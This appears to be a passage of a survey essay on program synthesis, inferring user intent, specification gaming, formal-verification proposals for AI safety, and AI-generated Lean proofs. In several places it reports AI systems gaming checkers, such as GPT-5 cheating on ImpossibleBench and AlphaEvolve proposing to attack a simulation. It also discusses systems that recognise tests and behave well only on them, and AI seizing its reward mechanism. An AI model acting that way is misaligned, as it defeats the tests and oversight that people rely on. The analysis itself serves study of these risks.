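| Cells 1–4 | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.046 | 0.19 |

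The segment 2–3 comes first, as most people would expect. Someone who wanted cells 1–4 would more likely have mentioned an end cell, because fewer segments reach the ends.

Pu and colleagues built a synthesizer of this kind for 17,976 programs that draw patterns on a 7-by-7 grid. In a study with 48 people recruited online, participants communicated patterns to it more efficiently than to a literal version. The method needs no training data from users. But the calculation compares every candidate program with every example the user might have given, and Pu and colleagues say it does not yet scale to the huge program spaces of leading synthesizers.

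The probabilities also depend on assumptions about the user. If the user instead names two filled cells at random, the probability of the segment 2–3 rises from 0.31 to 6/11, or about 0.55. Someone working in a spreadsheet may simply fill in the first row. "Richard Feynman" is then the example only because it was at the top of the column, and nothing can be inferred from the choice.

### Specifications that language models write from code

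Language models can use what they have learned about other people's programs to infer what a developer intended. This is useful when the developer wants a formal specification for existing code, because the code may contain bugs. The specification has to describe the intended behavior to expose a bug, since buggy code will satisfy a specification that only describes what the code already does.

In *Specify What?*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024) had GPT-4 write specifications for C programs, including eight in which they had planted errors that looked like typos. When GPT-4 could tell what a program was for, its specification usually followed that purpose and contradicted the faulty code, as it clearly did for a program that classifies triangles. But for a program that measures how different two words are, GPT-4 restated what the nearby loops did.

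GPT-4 relied heavily on names. Renaming a function from "testme" to "Bsearch" noticeably improved the specification it wrote for a binary search. Under the original name, GPT-4 identified the algorithm in its explanation, but its specification required little more than that the result be 0 or 1. Examples could also mislead it. Given two test cases with only 0s and 1s as inputs, it wrote a precondition limiting inputs to those values, although nothing in the code required this.

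In *Seeking Specifications*, the same team (Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson, 2025) repeated the work on 50 new programs with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. They report that the model failed to recognize a program's purpose in only three of nearly 600 attempts, all on programs with both a planted bug and a meaningless function name. Hiding the names otherwise made little difference. The model noticed 47 of 60 bugs in standard textbook programs but only 9 of 30 in famous, more intricate ones.

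Yet the model did not specify the intended behaviour even when it recognized it. One program was supposed to check whether a word reads the same backwards, but it compared the first letter with the end-of-string marker after the last one. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the error, reasoned that it had to annotate the code "as is", and wrote a specification that did not match the intent. According to the detailed results, the model made the same choice in every reasoning trace the team examined. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that such models almost always targeted the intended behaviour.

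The choice was a reasonable reading of the prompt, which asked for annotations that "describe the functional behavior of the program". When the team changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the specifications came closer to the intent. In both cases the model had inferred what the programmer wanted, but it also had to infer what the person requesting the specification wanted.

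*SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, resolves the question in favour of the code. Separate language-model agents plan, write, repair and criticize specifications for C programs, and a verifier checks the specifications. To find weak postconditions, *SpecAgent* uses a test much like *DafnyCert*'s, in which the verifier tries to prove that two calls with the same input must give the same result.

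On 50 programs from 14 real projects, 96.8% of SpecAgent's specifications were correct, and they covered 89.0% of the reference specifications. But "correct" means only that the specification allows everything the code does. For the faulty word-checking program, a statement of the intended behaviour would fail verification. The repair agent would then have to change the statement to match the code, because SpecAgent's agents are not allowed to change the code.

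SpecAgent's main purpose is to help a verifier prove some separate property, such as the absence of crashes. For this, the verifier needs an accurate description of each function, bugs included. The user's intent is expressed in the property to be proved. SpecAgent's specifications were enough to prove 604 of 811 such properties, compared with 523 for OpenAI's Codex. Someone who wanted the specifications to reveal bugs would need a different measure of success.

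### A written reward as evidence of a goal

In AI safety, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) apply the same reasoning to reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design*. They propose that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the true goal, not as the definition of that goal. They compare the designer to a speaker in the theory of pragmatics.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer writes a reward that works in tests on dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If the robot takes the reward literally, it drives straight through the lava.

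Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is how good the robot's behaviour in the training environment would be, judged by the true reward, if it followed the written one. β is how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. The robot then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

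P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward)

The true reward might penalize lava or ignore it. With no lava in training, V is the same for both possibilities, so the written reward is equally likely under either. The robot remains uncertain about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it.

The method can also help with a misleading sensor. In training, two sensors always agree about what is a target. Later, some cells look like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot heads for those cells, while the cautious one goes to a target that both sensors recognize. In small simulated worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their approach substantially outperformed the literal one. They used approximations because exact inference requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might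 have written, which is impractical even in such small worlds.

### Confident errors

An inferred intent is itself a specification that the tool has partly written, and a bad prior can make it wrong.

Suppose a ranker gives the program that wrote "Ms Wolfram" 20 times the weight of the intended one. After the Feynman example, the wrong program gets about 95% of the probability the two share. The user then adds correct examples for Robert, Roger and Ralph. Both programs fit all of them, so the odds are still 20 to 1 after four examples. The odds can change only if the user adds an example with a first name that doesn't begin with R.

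The prior matters in the same way for the robot. Suppose that crossing the lava saves 4 points, that the true reward may penalize it by 100, and that the robot gives this a probability of p. The expected gain from crossing is:

4 − 100p

A robot that maximizes expected reward will cross if p is below 4%. No amount of training without lava can correct a p that is too low. Cautious planning offers some protection by giving extra weight to bad outcomes, but only those the robot considers possible. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set of rewards a designer could write. A larger set is more likely to contain the real goal, but the robot then needs a prior over more possibilities that its training never tests.

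If the correct program is not among the candidates, more evidence can produce false certainty. Suppose the three programs in the spreadsheet example are the only candidates, and the user adds "Mr Wolfram" as a second example. Only the third program fits, so its probability rises to 1. If the next name is Marie Curie, it writes "Mr Curie". A question about that row would reveal the mistake, but a tool that asks only when its candidates disagree would not ask it. TiCoder has the same limitation when a language model misinterprets a request the same way in every program it writes.

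## What the record implies for powerful AI and formal guarantees

A spreadsheet tool that writes "Mr Curie" does little harm, but some AI safety researchers expect the same kind of mistake to be dangerous in much more capable systems, and cite specification gaming as evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and proposes a remedy based on formal proof.

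### The argument from synthesis to powerful AI

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. To make an AI system solve open-ended problems reliably, in situations unlike those it trained on, developers must give it a formal statement of success.
2. Such a statement leaves a substantial gap between what the developers specified and what they intended.
3. A strong enough search finds behaviour that falls into this gap, and selects it.
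4. When the system is powerful, some of that behaviour does serious harm.

It follows that powerful systems optimized against formal objectives will sometimes do serious harm unless something other than the objective prevents it. Dalrymple and colleagues state the first two premises almost in these words, but the conclusion also depends on the other two.

Language models take requests in ordinary language, so developers don't always need to supply a formal statement of the objective. They do need one wherever scoring is automatic, as in training against automatic checkers, and for any outer procedure that keeps the best-scoring output. Codex could read that the user wanted a C compiler, but the search around it still kept the table of stored answers.

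The best evidence is for the gap between specification and intent. Most of the verified programs that *DafnyCert* examined, for example, had weak specifications. The gap isn't inevitable, since a short formula can specify factoring completely, but it tends to remain where the intent consists of conventions and side effects. Most of what people would want from an AI system acting in the world, such as not misleading anyone, looks more like these cases than like factoring, though this is a judgment and nobody has measured it.

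The premise about search holds only under some conditions. The risk is highest when the loophole is much easier than the job.

The record contains almost no evidence for the premise about serious harm. Its worst outcomes are things like a reopened security hole in an image library. Dalrymple and colleagues support the premise with two other arguments. They argue first that greater intelligence is a large advantage in a conflict of interests, as when a chess novice plays a grandmaster, and second that a system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal and may instead take control of the mechanism that rewards it. GenProg's failures are not evidence for the first argument, because GenProg has no interests that could conflict with anyone's.

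### Four differences between synthesizers and powerful AI

People collect cases of gaming because they are striking, and they rarely record programs that worked as intended. The audits are better evidence because they count successes as well as failures. But each audit gives a rate for particular tools and tests, often ones that somebody already suspected were weak, so none of these rates carries over to AI systems in general.

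Unlike classical synthesizers, language models also have a model of the user's intent, which should prevent many mistakes like the empty-list one. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the smaller tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. But a model that understands the user's purpose can also understand the checker. AlphaEvolve's language model understood the puzzle about the three guards well enough to propose attacking the simulation. Knowing the intent helps only if the training or the prompt leads the model to act on it.

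Those two differences make the record look worse than powerful AI might turn out to be. The next two work the other way.

After GenProg removed a web server's POST handling, its developers added a test and ran it again. Most of the repairs in the record likewise began when someone looked at a bad result that had not yet hurt anyone. If an AI system released a dangerous substance, its developers could not undo the harm by fixing the system and running it again, so they would need confidence in it beforehand. Testing can provide only limited confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of completing that distance without one. The estimate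 also stops applying if other drivers change their behavior, for instance by driving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

Finally, an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested. A candidate program in STOKE cannot distinguish a test input from a real one, but a more capable system might recognize the features of a test and behave well only on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that empirical testing can hardly rule this out, because it has to assume that test inputs resemble those in real use. A proof that covers every input, whether or not the system recognizes it as a test, does not need this assumption.

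### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines an AI system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the notation of program synthesis, the strongest guarantee of this kind would be:

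∀x. φ(x, M(x, P(x)))

P(x) is what the AI system does in situation x, M models what then happens in the world, and φ is the safety specification. In an ordinary synthesis problem φ applies to the program's output, but here it applies to the consequences M predicts from that output. An error in M can therefore make the guarantee worthless even if the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. They require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to include too many effects rather than too few. For the specification, they suggest using several at once or a probability distribution over them, which resembles the uncertainty about the true goal in inverse reward design. One of their examples is a rule that the system never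 takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Writing this rule as φ requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalize in general.

They compare the state of AI with early civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

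*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach as a research direction, while noting that world models "remain challenging to construct". It also lists a more modest version, in which software distils what a neural network has learned into formally verified code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a toy case. Software extracted the algorithm from a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote it in Python. A Dafny proof then established that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Program synthesis is part of the remedy here, and it works because addition is easy to specify. As an example of knowledge that would resist this treatment, the Singapore document says that a physicist could program a rocket's steering but not the image processing by which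 they recognize their mother.

### The dispute over models and specifications

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no such guarantee about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

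Dickson considers biology even harder. To predict exactly what a new virus does to people, a world model would have to simulate a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one deliberately minimal cell's life. For misinformation, even the specification is unclear, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people.

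A commenter on Dickson's post calls this a straw man, because nobody needs to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The commenter is right, since a machine can check sequences against a list, but such a specification also accepts every dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dickson's objection does apply to the much broader aim that the post quotes from Dalrymple and colleagues, which is to bound the "risk of harmful applications".

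Steve Omohundro, who had co-written an earlier proposal for provably safe systems, answered in the comments. Omohundro's reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes several points:

- Engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems. They can design systems so that verification is feasible.
- Physicists have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena, and each branch of engineering has formal models of its own field.
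- An untrusted AI system can supply a design together with a proof that it meets stated goals, and a trusted checker can verify the proof cheaply.

The last point is strong, and it describes how people already use Lean. Another commenter objected to the point about physics, arguing that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict the details of how water freezes under pressure. Engineers' models work because experiments have shown which approximations to make. The bridges fit this account too. Dickson notes that structural models let engineers estimate how likely a bridge is to fail, but not guarantee that it won't.

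Another commenter distinguishes proving that a program resists attack, which requires a description of that program, from proving that it never damages anything else, which requires a description of everything else. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests from the program might trigger an undiscovered bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, and a specification of the program alone could not rule this out.

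When pressed, Omohundro described the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks by proving properties of software, cryptography and hardware. Critics mostly welcome this goal. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, supports using AI to write verified tools but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure outside the protected part.

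Omohundro also reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI systems have reached at least that level, so the verifier now looks like the easiest of the three parts. Dickson's main objections concern the world model and the specification, and better provers do little to address them.

### What the SP1 Hypercube proofs covered

Verified software is a favourable test case for the proposal because a computer's instructions are far easier to model than a human body. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and issues a cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly. It follows RISC-V, a public standard for processor instructions. In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind, a firm that does formal verification, announced that they had proved its core correct in Lean for 62 instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal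 Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, counted complete and correct proofs for 51.

| Group of instructions | Announced | Proved | Problem with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem assumes that the same value is both 0 and 1 |
| Control flow, such as jumps | 10 | 7 | Two have no theorem, and one theorem excludes some valid inputs |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | One has no theorem, and six depend on unfinished proofs; four of those six also describe the wrong behaviour |

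The theorem that excludes valid inputs concerns JALR, an instruction that adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0 and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 skipped setting the last digit to 0 and required the sum to be divisible by 4, so a valid program that produced 1,001 crashed SP1. The theorem did not apply to this case because it assumed that the unadjusted sum was divisible by 4. A comment in the source code marked this assumption as provable from a newer version of SP1.

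Ordinary testing found the bug when SP1 failed two of the 64 tests in a standard RISC-V suite, including the one for JALR. Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem's goal and assumptions and judge whether they were reasonable, which turned up the contradictory assumptions and the wrong descriptions.

None of this let anyone forge a certificate. The verification effort had set out to prove that SP1 accepts only correct steps, and the JALR bug made SP1 reject some correct ones. An attacker might have used the bug to interrupt the service, but compilers almost never produce such jumps, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. A copying error caused the theorem's contradictory assumptions, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the error was corrected. The 51 good proofs are real guarantees about single steps. Extending them to a whole run requires further assumptions, such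 as that memory stays consistent, which the announcement had listed.

Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) sorts such failures into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions. SP1 had all three. The newsletter's example is leftpad, a function that pads text to a given width. Verified versions produce the right number of characters, but the user wants text that lines up on the screen, and character count doesn't match displayed width for some Hebrew letters with added marks. Proving that the text lines up would require dealing with Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long.

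The faults in SP1's theorems did little damage because nobody was optimizing against the theorems. But the theorem for the instruction that loads two bytes describes a load of one byte, so a synthesizer searching for the smallest circuit that satisfied it could have returned a circuit that loads only one byte.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Pure mathematics needs no world model, and there formal guarantees have held up against extremely strong search. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines. People could certify it within a day, without reading it or understanding its strategy, because the statement it had to prove is so short. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function, written ζ, equals zero:

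∀s. (ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …) → the real part of s is 1/2

The formal version was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put it there. So other people had settled the specification well before the proof existed, and they had no stake in making the proof easy.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. To check the statement, volunteers put it in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) documents further checks. Together, the checks block most of the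 tricks found in program synthesis.

| Check on the Riemann proof | Trick or fault that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement | A formula that looks right but means something else, as in task LC0033 |
| The Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte | A changed definition, for example of the zeta function |
| The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms | A false claim accepted without proof |
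| Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof | An error in one checker |
| The checkers read an inert export of the proof | Code in the submission that interferes with its checker |

The precautions about checkers had a practical reason. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that 2026 saw a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner had not seen any AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked to, but still built a new checker, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the Riemann proof went through that checker.

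Some theorems are harder to state. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could have assumed so.

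Xena also shows a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and no proof of it would compile. An error that makes a statement too strong tends to be caught this way, but one that makes it too weak usually isn't, because it only makes the proof easier.

### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem

A correct proof of a carefully written statement can still disappoint the people who care about the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether they can "blow up", meaning the speed becomes infinite at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that they can, along with a Lean version.

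The proof uses a specially constructed outside force. Option C of the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows this, but most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett describes the result as exploiting a loophole in the question. He reports the mathematician Luis Silvestre's view that it settles the prize problem but leaves the most important question about the equations open. Within two weeks, three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

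Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whose intent is meant. The official statement explicitly offers the option, and Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the method, points out that all known fluids are under some outside force. In Silvestre's view, the wording allowed an answer to a different question. Checking the proof in Lean could not have settled the disagreement, because both sides accept that the proof is correct.

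Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster solved the version without a force in November. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that their proof was checked in Lean and also made with heavy use of AI. It takes a different route, converting a numerical approximation into an exact solution. Tao adds that the result still needs a proper, professionally written proof. In a September post on related equations, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) had called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for mathematical understanding, and no formula in Lean expresses such understanding.
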